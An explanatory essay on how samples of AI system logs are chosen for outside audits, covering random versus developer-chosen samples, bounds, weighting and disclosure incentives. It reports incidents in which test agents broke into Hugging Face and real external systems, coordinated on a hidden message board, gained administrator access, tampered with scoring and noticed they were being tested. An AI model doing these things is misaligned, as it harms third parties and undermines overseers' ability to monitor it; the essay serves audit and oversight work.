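# Who chooses the sample when auditors review an AI system's logs

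## What is in an AI system's logs, and who can choose what auditors see?

In an AI audit, someone outside the company that built an AI system examines the system or the company. Much of the evidence is in the system's logs, the stored records of what it received, wrote and did. The company holds these logs, and they are usually far too large for an outsider to read in full, so someone has to choose a sample for the auditor to review.

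Suppose a company's AI system has produced 100,000 transcripts, each the full record of one attempt at one task. An auditor reads 300 of them and finds nothing wrong. If the 300 were drawn at random, this is decent evidence against common faults, because a fault in 1% of transcripts would very probably have turned up. It is poor evidence against rare ones, because the sample would almost certainly have missed a disaster confined to five transcripts. If the company picked the 300 by hand, the clean result is compatible with nearly anything in the other 99,700. If the auditor searched for the most alarming transcripts and read the top 300, the strength of the evidence depends on how good the search was at finding faults. Even if all three methods selected the same 300 transcripts, the clean result would support a different conclusion in each case.

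### Terms

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Log | Any stored record of what an AI system received, produced or did |
| Run | One attempt by a model at one task, from start to finish |
| Transcript | The full record of one run or conversation, including messages, tool calls and, where the company keeps it, the model's written reasoning |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning a model writes before or between its actions |
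| Developer | The company that built the AI system and holds its logs |
| Auditor | Any outside person or body that examines the system or its records to reach a conclusion, including evaluators and incident investigators |
| Population | All the records about which the audit wants to draw a conclusion |
| Sampling frame | The list of records from which someone actually draws the sample, which may leave out part of the population |
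| Coverage | The share of the relevant records that the auditor's dataset contains |
| Redaction | Removal of information from a record or report before others see it |

### What a log contains

A chatbot answers a user over several turns of conversation. An agent works through a task largely by itself, choosing each action and using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Both leave logs. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), these may contain the model's inputs (prompts, instructions, user messages), its outputs (replies, chain of thought, tool calls), tool results, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes.

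A chatbot's log often comes to a few pages. An agent's log is harder to assemble. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into what the agent had at the start, the loop of steps it took, and its final output together with the grading. Even the starting material can take some work to reconstruct, because it comes partly from the test, partly from the software around the model and partly from the model's provider.

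Small omissions from logs can hide important evidence. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, error messages from the tools included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. Researchers noticed this only later, and anyone working from logs that left out the tools' replies could not have noticed it at all.

Logs are worth reading because very different behaviour can produce the same pass or fail result. An agent that fixes a bug may have understood it, or may have copied the fix from the project's history. Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from a test in which agents act as an airline's customer service desk, and found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents got right on all five tries from 20.8% to 40.0%.

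Nobody reads all of the logs, though. One worked example in Dubois and colleagues' guide, modest by current standards, uses 40 security puzzles with ten runs at each. Each run could use up to 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the 400 runs could reach a billion. At 250 words a minute, a person would need around 125 hours to read a single run of that length, and nearly nineteen years of full-time work to read three hundred. Most transcripts are shorter. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes many of its own as equal to dozens of pages, but it produces thousands of them.

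So machines do most of the reading. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered it infeasible to check every transcript by hand for cheating, so it had language models score them, as described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Probably the largest search so far was in 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. The first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed.

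### Where the choices come in

Before an auditor opens a log file, other people have made several decisions about what is in it. Many of the clearest examples come from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation.

The first decision is what to record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the transcripts OpenAI supplied had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which the investigators had to reconstruct. Logs can also lack labels. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes eleven months in which Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms. An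 auditor who later searched for exchanges flagged by the filters would have found none of these chats.

Where no law sets a minimum, the developer largely decides how long to keep the records. Records can also change until somebody makes a safe copy. The agents in the Hugging Face attack coordinated on an improvised message board, which OpenAI copied on July 20, a week after the attack ended. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. METR thought it unlikely that they had materially altered the board but could not rule this out.

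Then someone decides which models and dates the review covers. OpenAI limited its investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded earlier use of such message boards in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. When Anthropic reported on a review of 141,006 runs that summer, the office of US Representative Greg Casar asked in a follow-up letter what period, models and types of evaluation the number covered. The number is hard to interpret without those details.

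Once the scope is agreed, someone still has to compile the sampling frame, which is the list from which the sample is drawn. Anthropic meant its review to cover cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and it found three incidents in which models broke into real outside systems. But the company had used an AI-run search to find the relevant transcripts, and the search missed a batch that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

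Ordinary data preparation can also shrink the sampling frame. Dubois and colleagues list removing incomplete runs as a routine step in preparing a database, and for most purposes that is sensible. But in the Hugging Face case, some agents crashed their own runs while experimenting on the test's scoring system, and a filter for completed runs might well have removed those runs.

No one draws records until this point. Dubois and colleagues suggest, for instance, pulling successful runs with suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut.

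After the sample is drawn, the developer may redact material. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's review covered the redactions made for the public version (METR, 2026). Finally, someone decides which excerpts to publish. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted over a hundred passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed METR to publish thirty of them, and METR paraphrased some of the others. Anthropic published the full transcript of the incident that worried it most, which was one of the seven runs involved in the four incidents.

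Each of these decisions limits the ones after it. Even a perfectly fair draw cannot include a record that nobody kept or that never made it onto the list. An auditor who has the full list can check the draw by repeating it, but needs a second source to find out what the list is missing. Many of the early decisions involve no intent to hide anything, since engineers choose logging settings long before anyone knows there will be an audit. That makes those decisions more forgivable, but the gap in the evidence is just as large.

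### Four ways to pick

A developer-chosen sample contains records the developer picked by hand or by a rule it set. In an auditor-chosen sample, the auditor picks the records, either at random or through a search it designed. Random sampling selects records by chance, with a known probability for each. A targeted search selects records by keyword, by classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or by another sign of relevance.

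The first two are about who picks the sample and the last two are about how, so either of the first two can be combined with either of the last two. A sample can truthfully be called random even if the developer did a lot to shape it.

A research pilot that Anthropic ran in 2026 is about the best-documented case, and it was in many ways generous. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote their own questions about how people use Claude. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company took a random sample of about 250,000 conversations for each group and had Claude answer the group's questions about each conversation. The researchers received tallies and descriptions of clusters of similar conversations, but not the conversations themselves. They were free to publish findings that Anthropic might not like.

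But the frame held only conversations from individual users on Free, Pro and Max plans, within a fixed window in April and May 2026. It excluded business customers on Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who reaches Claude through the API, the connection that other companies' software uses. For Claude Code, the company's programming agent, it included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Anthropic also dropped any cluster below a minimum size, then redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.33% of the open-ended clusters it reviewed for each group, in part to avoid publicising ways around its safeguards.

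Most of these restrictions have decent reasons, above all privacy. One also helped the research, because the window for METR's data straddled a model release and METR could compare usage before and after. Readers can still learn a good deal from the results about how consumers used Claude that spring, but nothing about businesses, however large the sample. The results are also poorly suited to finding anything rare, because small clusters are left out.

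### How often, whether ever, and why

Whether that is a defect depends on what the auditors are trying to find out. In assessing its four incidents, Anthropic asked three kinds of question and approached each differently.

One question Anthropic wanted to answer was how often Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, had excused reckless or dishonest acts during training on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. The company sampled training episodes from families of tasks, graded them, and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. It found a rate of about 0.025%, or one episode in 4,000. Estimating a rate this low requires a large random sample, or at least a large one in which the probability of selecting each episode is known. A random sample of 300 episodes would most likely contain no cases.

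Another question was whether there had been any further incidents. The scan of 481 million transcripts was meant to answer it, and found none of similar or greater severity. A representative sample is close to useless for this question, because the answer depends almost entirely on how many of the transcripts are searched. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the burden of proof also changes. When the target is a rare and obvious event, such as an agent deleting a database, a person can quickly discard false alarms, so the search should be built to miss as little as possible.

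The hardest question was why the models had attacked real targets. A few cases may be enough to answer this if the auditor has the complete records, including the full instructions the model received, and something to compare them with. Anthropic re-ran its models from chosen points in the incident transcripts and altered the evidence they saw, to check whether their actions changed. The results overturned part of the company's first account. In July, it had largely taken the models' written reasoning at face value and concluded that they attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It found no single root cause in training.

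A sample that suits one of these questions can badly mislead on another. Dubois and colleagues recommend deliberately over-sampling rare but important material, such as mental health crises that make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations. If an auditor fills half the sample with these crises, it will help show how the chatbot handles them, but anyone who takes the sample as a picture of ordinary use will think crises are ten times as common as they are. The auditor can easily correct for this using the sampling rates, but not if the developer built the sample and did not disclose them.

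### Choosing the records and choosing the auditor

People who distrust company audits are often worried instead that the company picks and pays the auditor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) discuss this at length in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and audit firms, and standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor.

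Those measures protect the auditor's judgment but don't affect what the auditor gets to see. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. It could not query OpenAI's systems for data directly and had to ask for datasets that OpenAI then put together. Conversely, a company could pay an auditor and give it unrestricted access to the logs.

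The two problems sometimes overlap. Anthropic chose the partners for its pilot partly because it already had relationships with them and trusted them to cope with a rough first version, so the same company selected both the researchers and the sampling frame. Even an unpaid auditor may want to be invited back. METR acknowledged that, while investigating OpenAI, it was aware its work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. It said this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting its report, but it stands by the report's conclusions.

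## How far can a chosen sample mislead?

Suppose again that a company's AI system has produced 100,000 runs. In 100 of them, or 0.1%, the agent did something an auditor would want to know about. The auditor knows how many runs there are but not how many are faulty. The auditor sees a sample with nothing wrong in it and needs to know which fault rates that sample can rule out.

### If the draw was random

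If p is the fault rate, the chance that n randomly drawn runs are all fine is about (1 − p)^n. The exact chance is slightly lower because an auditor doesn't draw the same run twice, but the difference is small unless the sample covers much of the log. With p at 0.001, a random sample of 300 contains no bad runs 74% of the time, and a sample of 3,000 contains none about 5% of the time.

In practice, an auditor doesn't know the fault rate p and has to work backwards, finding the highest rate at which a clean sample of n runs would still turn up one time in twenty. That means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean random runs, an auditor can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%, and after 3,000, below about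 0.1%. The size of the log barely affects this limit, so 300 clean runs drawn at random from 100 million would support the same 1%.

The rule became known through medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) wrote about it for surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or serious injuries. None of the published series in the article included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. But the series were so small that the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in the largest and 12 in 100 in the smallest.

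### If the developer picked

The formula assumes that a bad run is as likely to enter the sample as a good one. Without that assumption, very little is left. Say the developer hands over 90,000 runs, all clean, and keeps 10,000. The overall fault rate is an average of the rates in the two piles, weighted by size:

p = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × w

Here w is the fault rate among the withheld runs. The auditor knows only that w is between 0 and 1, so p is between 0 and 10%.

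The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such bounds in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) explains that the width of the range equals the share of outcomes that nobody observed. More data of the same kind won't narrow it. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) also says that only better data, such as data with less of it missing, can do so.

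| Clean runs the auditor sees | Who or what chose them | Highest fault rate they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Random draw | About 1% (95% confidence) |
| 3,000 | Random draw | About 0.1% (95% confidence) |
| 300 | Developer | 99.7% |
| 90,000 | Developer | 10% |
| 99,000 | Developer | 1% |
| 99,900 | Developer | 0.1% |

On this measure, a developer would have to hand over 99,000 clean runs to match 300 random ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the developer, because the worst-case figures are certain and the random ones are wrong up to one time in twenty. But the gap is still large, and it comes entirely from how the runs were chosen. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for checks on AI answers. The checked answers alone support only worst-case bounds, and a margin of error requires random selection.

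A random draw from an incomplete list has both problems. If the auditor draws 3,000 runs at random from the 90,000 and finds nothing, the rate among the 90,000 is probably below 0.1%, but the rate in the whole log could still be as high as 10.1%. Drawing another 3,000 would lower the 10.1% by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

An obvious objection to the worst-case estimate is that nobody believes all 10,000 withheld runs are bad. William Cochran, who had helped propose a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, wrote in 1977 that the resulting error figures were too large to be useful. Manski replies that researchers can narrow the range by adding assumptions, but that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. The estimate drops to zero if the auditor assumes that the withheld runs are like the others, and the ceiling is 0.2% if the auditor assumes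 that at most 2% of them are bad.

I think Manski has the better of this, at least for audits, because the bound makes it obvious where the 2% came from. If it came from the developer, the auditor has not checked anything. (What a company's motives imply about the withheld runs is a matter for game theory, which comes next.)

### How a tiny correlation ruins a huge sample

Worst-case bounds give the furthest that a sample could be from the truth. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for how far off it actually is:

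error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the sample average minus the population average. The share of the population sampled is f, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a yes-or-no outcome. The most important term is ρ, the correlation across all runs between being in the sample and being bad. It is zero when selection is unrelated to badness, and negative when bad runs are less likely to be sampled.

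The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the sample was chosen. Each run gets two values, the first 1 if the run is in the sample and 0 if not, and the second 1 if the run is bad and 0 if not. The sample's fault rate minus the true rate equals the covariance of these values divided by f. The covariance is their correlation times their standard deviations, which are √(f(1 − f)) for the first and σ for the second, so dividing by f gives Meng's expression.

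In the example, f is 0.9, so the middle term is √(0.1/0.9), or 0.333, and σ is 0.0316. If the developer withholds all 100 bad runs, the sample's fault rate is zero and the error is −0.001. ρ is then −0.001/(0.333 × 0.0316), or about −0.095.

The correlation of −0.095 is the lowest possible here, since there are no more bad runs to withhold, though most researchers would call a correlation of that size negligible. It is about 30 times the typical size under random sampling, which is 1/√(N − 1) for a population of N, or 0.003 here. By Meng's measure of effective sample size, the 90,000 chosen runs give an estimate about as far off as a random sample of 1,000 typically would, but the random sample would also come with a valid margin of error. Someone who mistook the 90,000 for a random sample and applied the rule of three would put the fault rate below 1 in 30,000, when it is 1 in 1,000.

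In Meng's example, the 2016 US presidential election, survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and telling pollsters how one would vote. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

An auditor can't calculate ρ from the sample, however, because the sample contains only selected runs. Pollsters find out how wrong they were on election night, but auditors may never find out. Small samples are especially hard to judge. If the developer picks 300 clean runs by hand, ρ is only −0.0017, well within what chance produces, so the sample looks exactly like an honestly drawn one.

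*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to a later application of Meng's framework, objects that the framework leaves out every source of survey error except selection. Meng does say that the formula holds only when the recorded values are trustworthy. In a log audit, this condition is hard to meet because the reader must judge each transcript correctly.

### Where random sampling struggles

If only five of the 100,000 runs were bad, an auditor would have to draw about 45,000 at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad run. If only one were bad, the auditor would have to draw 95,000, so sampling would save little work over reading everything.

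Measuring a rate takes more runs than detecting a problem. Suppose the auditor reads 3,000 random runs and finds three bad ones, the average result in the main example. The 95% interval for the true rate is then about 0.02% to 0.29%, a fourteenfold range. Published evaluations have the same difficulty. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a 2025 test by Schoen and colleagues in which one model did no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 930.

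Linked runs create another difficulty. Suppose the 100,000 runs come in 1,000 batches of 100, and all the bad ones are in a single batch because the agents in it were working together. If the auditor draws 3,000 individual runs, the chance of missing the incident is still about 5%. If the auditor requests 30 whole batches because that is easier, the total is also 3,000 runs, but the chance of missing the incident is 97%. However, an individual run from the bad batch may look harmless by itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated on a message board, and a transcript of an agent following a suggestion can be hard to interpret without the transcript of the agent that made it. A sensible compromise is to draw individual runs and then pull everything connected to the suspicious ones.

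If the auditor ignores links between runs, the margin of error will also be too small, because 100 bad runs from one incident provide much less evidence about future incidents than 100 separate failures would. One remedy is to calculate the margin by resampling whole groups of linked runs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with reviews of 82 scientific papers, redrawing entire papers 10,000 times instead of treating each pair of reviewers' comments as independent.

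If a reader recognises only a share s of the bad runs in the sample, the chance of finding none rises to about (1 − sp)^n, and the rule of three becomes 3/(ns). Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) planned their work this way in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They calculated that ruling out a 5% fault rate would take about 75 transcripts found clean by human readers who catch 80% of flaws, or 120 found clean by an AI scanner that catches half. In the main example, a reader who catches half of the bad runs would find none in the 3,000 random runs 22% of the time, compared with 5% for a reader who catches them all.

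A catch rate of one half may be optimistic. In Mohl and colleagues' tests, the share of flaws that a single scanner caught ranged from 17% to 93%, depending on the model and the kind of flaw. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an AI judge caught about a fifth of the defects in a commercial system, and a catch rate that low would raise the 22% to 55%. People also tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) discusses this tendency, called the prevalence effect.

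False alarms are, if anything, worse. A reader who catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones will flag 1.08% of runs when the true fault rate is 0.1%, more than ten times too many. A standard correction, which Choi and colleagues apply to AI judges, subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flag rate, then divides by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. But if the auditor believes the false-alarm rate is 1.1% when it is 1%, the corrected fault rate is negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise finds that the correction becomes unstable when a judge is poor at telling good from bad. The individual scanners in Mohl and colleagues' study had false-alarm rates of 3% to 16%, far too high to measure a fault rate of 0.1% by counting flags, though they can still be very useful for deciding what a person should read.

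### Searching and counting at the same time

An auditor can search for bad runs and still get a valid estimate of how common they are. The auditor divides the log into groups, called strata, and samples randomly within each group, but at different rates. Each sampled run is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the auditor read one in 49 runs from a group, each bad run found there counts as 49 bad runs.

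Suppose a scanner flags 2,000 of the 100,000 runs, including 80 of the 100 bad ones. The auditor has time to read 3,000 runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the log | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Bad runs | 80 | 20 |
| Runs the auditor reads | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Weight of each run | 2 | 49 |
| Bad runs found, on average | 40 | 0.4 |
| Weighted estimate, on average | 80 | 20 |

The auditor finds about 40 bad runs, while a simple random sample of 3,000 would find three. The weighted estimate averages 100, the true number, with a typical error of about 32 bad runs, compared with 57 for the simple random sample. Without the weights, the estimated fault rate would be 40 in 3,000, or 1.3%, which is thirteen times too high.

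The weak point is the unflagged pile. About two times in three, the auditor finds nothing there and estimates a total of around 80. The rest of the time, each find adds 49 at a stroke. Even after 2,000 clean unflagged runs, the rule of three leaves room for about 147 bad ones in that pile. It is tempting to spend the whole budget on flagged runs, where the finds are, but then the auditor would learn nothing about what the scanner missed. (Lawyers have a name for a random check of the discarded pile, an elusion test.)

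The estimate doesn't depend on a good scanner. If the scanner flagged runs at random, the weighted estimate would still be right on average, only less precise. Choi and colleagues demonstrate this with AI models' stated confidence in their own answers, which was often badly inflated but still useful for forming groups. How the auditor divides the reading matters more. With 200 checked answers from GPT-5.5 on a large exam, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when they drew from each confidence group in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when they drew equally from every group. A simple random sample would give an error of about 2.8 points.

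Mohl and colleagues used the weighted design on real transcripts of agents taking standard tests. For each test, they aimed to have people check 25 transcripts that the scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not, and then weighted the results. Even so, they struggled to find the 100 confirmed flaws they wanted for measuring what share a scanner catches. The better of their two scanners for broken tools caught an estimated 74% of cases, with a 95% interval of 42% to 100%.

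The weights work only if somebody records the selection probabilities when the sample is drawn. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI, drew 800 of 26,079 candidate passages across 150 groups and kept the exact probability for every group, which nobody could have worked out afterwards from the 800 passages.

Every run also needs some chance of selection, since no weight can make up for a chance of zero. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) ensures this in its procedure for auditing labelled data by mixing random draws with draws from the groups where the results are most uncertain. The procedure updates the margin of error after each record in a way that lets the auditor stop as soon as the margin is small enough. Any runs that the developer has kept off the list have no chance of selection, so the auditor has to fall back on worst-case bounds for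 them.

### Failures too rare to sample

The discussion so far has been about what happened in an existing log. Researchers are also trying to estimate how often a model would fail if someone ran it again, when failures are far too rare for plain sampling to measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses that finding one such failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

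Safety tests use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate risk at larger scales from a small test. For each query, the researchers measure the probability of a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if every answer observed was harmless. The highest of these probabilities grow along a fairly regular curve as the number of queries rises, so the researchers fit the curve to the top ten and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method relies on the test queries resembling the real ones, and ten data points are not many for fitting a curve.

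Another approach, called importance sampling, is to alter the model so that it fails often, then correct the failure count with the same kind of weighting as before. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to produce a particular failure, that failure counts as one thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used this method, adjusting models' internal activity to estimate how often they flatter users or make things up. The estimates were at least as accurate as those from plain sampling at every sample size tested.

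Reichherzer and colleagues worked with a small model, Qwen3-8B, that had extra training to write a secure comparison of two passwords or similar secrets. It still occasionally wrote an insecure one, but so rarely that 2,000 runs would typically show no failures. They compared the model's word probabilities before and after the extra training, then pushed the model in the opposite direction until it failed often. In one batch of 1,024 runs, it failed 124 times. From such a batch they estimated the trained model's failure rate before this change, either by weighting the failures or by measuring how fast the failure rate was changing and extrapolating. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting, and the method could estimate rates of about 1 in 100,000 with around 1,000 labelled runs. Weighting sometimes gave badly wrong estimates when failures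 took several forms, because the altered model did not always reproduce all of them.

This requires access to both versions of the model and their full word probabilities, which a developer has but an outside auditor usually does not. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs only query access, but claims accuracy only in the range where plain sampling could check the results.

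These methods could make a filtered log look suspicious, but none of them can show an auditor what is in the 10,000 withheld runs. If re-running the model under the original conditions gave a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a fair selection of 90,000 runs should contain about 90 failures, and a developer who handed over 90,000 runs with none would need to explain why. However, the auditor would need to know the original conditions, and would probably have to get them from the developer.

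## What can an auditor infer when the company picks the evidence?

If a developer hands over 90,000 clean runs and withholds 10,000, the worst-case bound counts all 10,000 as bad. Whether an auditor should believe that nearly all of them are bad depends on why the developer withheld them. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, mostly in cases where sellers know more than their buyers.

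### Why silence can count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a box of up to 100 apples who can withhold information but can't lie. If the seller says the box has "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty.

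The same reasoning applies to safety records. Suppose equal numbers of developers are good, middling and poor, and an auditor who knew each developer's level would score them 90, 60 and 30 respectively. Every developer wants a high score and has records that prove its level.

1. If all of them stay silent, the auditor gives each the average, 60. A good developer can get 90 by showing its records, so it does.
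2. The silent developers are now middling or poor, and their average is 45. A middling developer can get 60 by showing its records, so it does too.
3. Only poor developers are still silent, and the auditor scores silence at 30.

Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a version for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. Buyers assume that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so he does best to disclose everything that matters.

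An auditor who reasoned this way would treat the 10,000 withheld runs as faulty and act on a fault rate of 10%. This is harsh, but a developer whose withheld runs were mostly clean would rather produce them than accept a 10% rating. If developers expect this treatment, the auditor should seldom have to apply it.

### Where the argument fails for AI logs

In practice firms withhold a lot of information, so some of the assumptions must often be wrong. Nearly all of them are doubtful for AI logs.

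Grossman considered only statements that anyone can check at no cost, such as the number of oranges in a box. A transcript is harder to check because it is a text file on the developer's computers. To find out whether it is complete and unedited, an auditor needs something to compare it with, and usually has to ask the developer for that as well.

Buyers must also know that the seller has the evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price but not affect future earnings. One answer is that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast.

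In the three-level example, suppose half of all developers, whatever their quality, have no usable records, and the auditor can't tell which half. Good and middling developers with records still show them. The silent group then consists of developers without records, who average 60, and poor developers who are hiding theirs, so its average is 52.5. Staying silent raises a poor developer's score by 22.5 points and lowers the score of each honest developer without records by 7.5. Silent developers would score 37.5 if only one developer in ten lacked records, and about 31 if one in a hundred did.

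The excuse "we didn't log that" is more useful to a developer when missing logs are common. An auditor who reads a transcript without timestamps usually can't tell whether the developer never recorded them or left them out. The excuse loses most of its usefulness if the developer has publicly committed, before anything goes wrong, to recording certain things.

Outsiders can sometimes find out afterwards that a firm was hiding something. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider what happens when investors learn bad news from another source. If the managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared, they probably had it all along. A developer that produces reassuring transcripts only after a leak invites the same suspicion, though a weaker one, because it may not have read those transcripts before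 the leak.

Grossman's seller knows how many apples he has, but a developer can hold a log for months without knowing what is in it. Anthropic overlooked its fourth incident until it was assembling transcripts for METR. A developer may therefore stay silent because it doesn't know what its logs contain, and one that expects bad news has some reason not to look. An auditor can weaken that incentive by asking what searches the developer has run, as well as what it found.

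Disclosure also has drawbacks, because transcripts contain users' private conversations and commercial secrets. Even a developer with excellent records may prefer to withhold some for these reasons, and one with poor records can give the same reasons.

Unravelling also requires someone to penalize withholding. Grossman's buyers do this by paying less. An audit report with the verdict "we found no problems in the records we reviewed" rewards withholding, because a developer that handed over only its best tenth gets the same verdict as one that handed over everything. Readers could discount the verdict themselves, but only if the report includes the number of records that exist. Milgrom's full-disclosure result assumes that buyers can detect any withholding. He suggested studying a salesman whose amount of data nobody can verify, but did not analyze that case, which is the normal one for an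 outsider reviewing AI logs.

Milgrom studied buyers with too little time to take in everything. If a buyer can absorb only a few items, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. The buyer learns something this way if the items are scores. If a student shows their ten best marks out of fifty and the lowest is 55%, the other forty are no higher than 55%. But an auditor learns almost nothing if each run is either clean or bad. A developer can find 300 clean runs among 100,000 whether 100 or 90,000 of the 100,000 are bad, so good and dreadful developers would hand over samples that look the same.

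### Letting the company choose under the auditor's rule

Evidence chosen by an interested party can still be very informative if the listener decides beforehand what will count as proof. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) shows this with a claim that depends on five aspects. Each aspect holds or fails with equal probability, independently of the others, so there are 32 equally likely states. The claim is true if at least three aspects hold. The speaker knows all five but can prove only two.

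For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring works in at least three of its five products, but the auditor has time to look at evidence from only two.

If the auditor accepts any two proofs, the developer succeeds whenever at least two products pass, so the auditor is wrong in the ten states where exactly two pass. The auditor can reduce these errors by putting products 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4 and 5 in another, and accepting two proofs only if they come from the same group. A developer with a true claim can always comply, because any three passing products include two from the same group. If exactly two products pass, the developer can comply only when they are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5, so the auditor is wrong in four states instead of ten.

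An auditor who ignores the developer and checks two products at random does much worse. In a quarter of cases both products pass, and the claim is then true with probability 7/8; in another quarter both fail, and it is false with probability 7/8. In the other half, one passes and one fails, and the claim is as likely to be true as false. The auditor's lowest possible chance of error is therefore ¼ × ⅛ + ¼ × ⅛ + ½ × ½, which is 10/32.

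| What persuades the auditor | False claims accepted | True claims rejected | Errors in 32 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two passes, chosen by the developer | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Two neighbours in the list, chosen by the developer | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Two from the same group, chosen by the developer | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Products 1 and 2, named by the auditor | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Two products drawn at random, if both pass | 1 on average | 9 on average | 10 |

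Every rule makes at least four errors. When exactly three products pass, any two passes the developer shows could also have come from a state where only those two pass. The auditor must therefore either reject the true claim or accept a false one in at least one of the three corresponding two-pass states. There are ten states with exactly three passes, and each two-pass state corresponds to three of them. Accepting one false claim can therefore prevent at most three wrong rejections, so three such errors would cover only nine of the ten states.

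The group rule works because the developer has looked at all five products and searches them for a matching pair. If it can't produce one, the claim is certainly false, so the auditor learns something about products it wasn't shown. If it does produce one, the claim is true in 16 of the 20 possible states. A random check of two products gives the auditor no information about the other three.

The auditor has to leave the developer some choice, but not too much. Naming one pair and accepting all ten pairs both lead to ten errors. In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) studied how much choice to give a sender who can reveal only a limited number of signals.

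A listener should also set a higher standard for chosen evidence than for evidence found by chance. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a speaker wants to show that their average percentile rank on two tasks is at least 50, but can reveal only one of the two ranks. A listener who accepts any rank above the 50th percentile is wrong a quarter of the time, while one who requires the 67th is wrong a sixth of the time.

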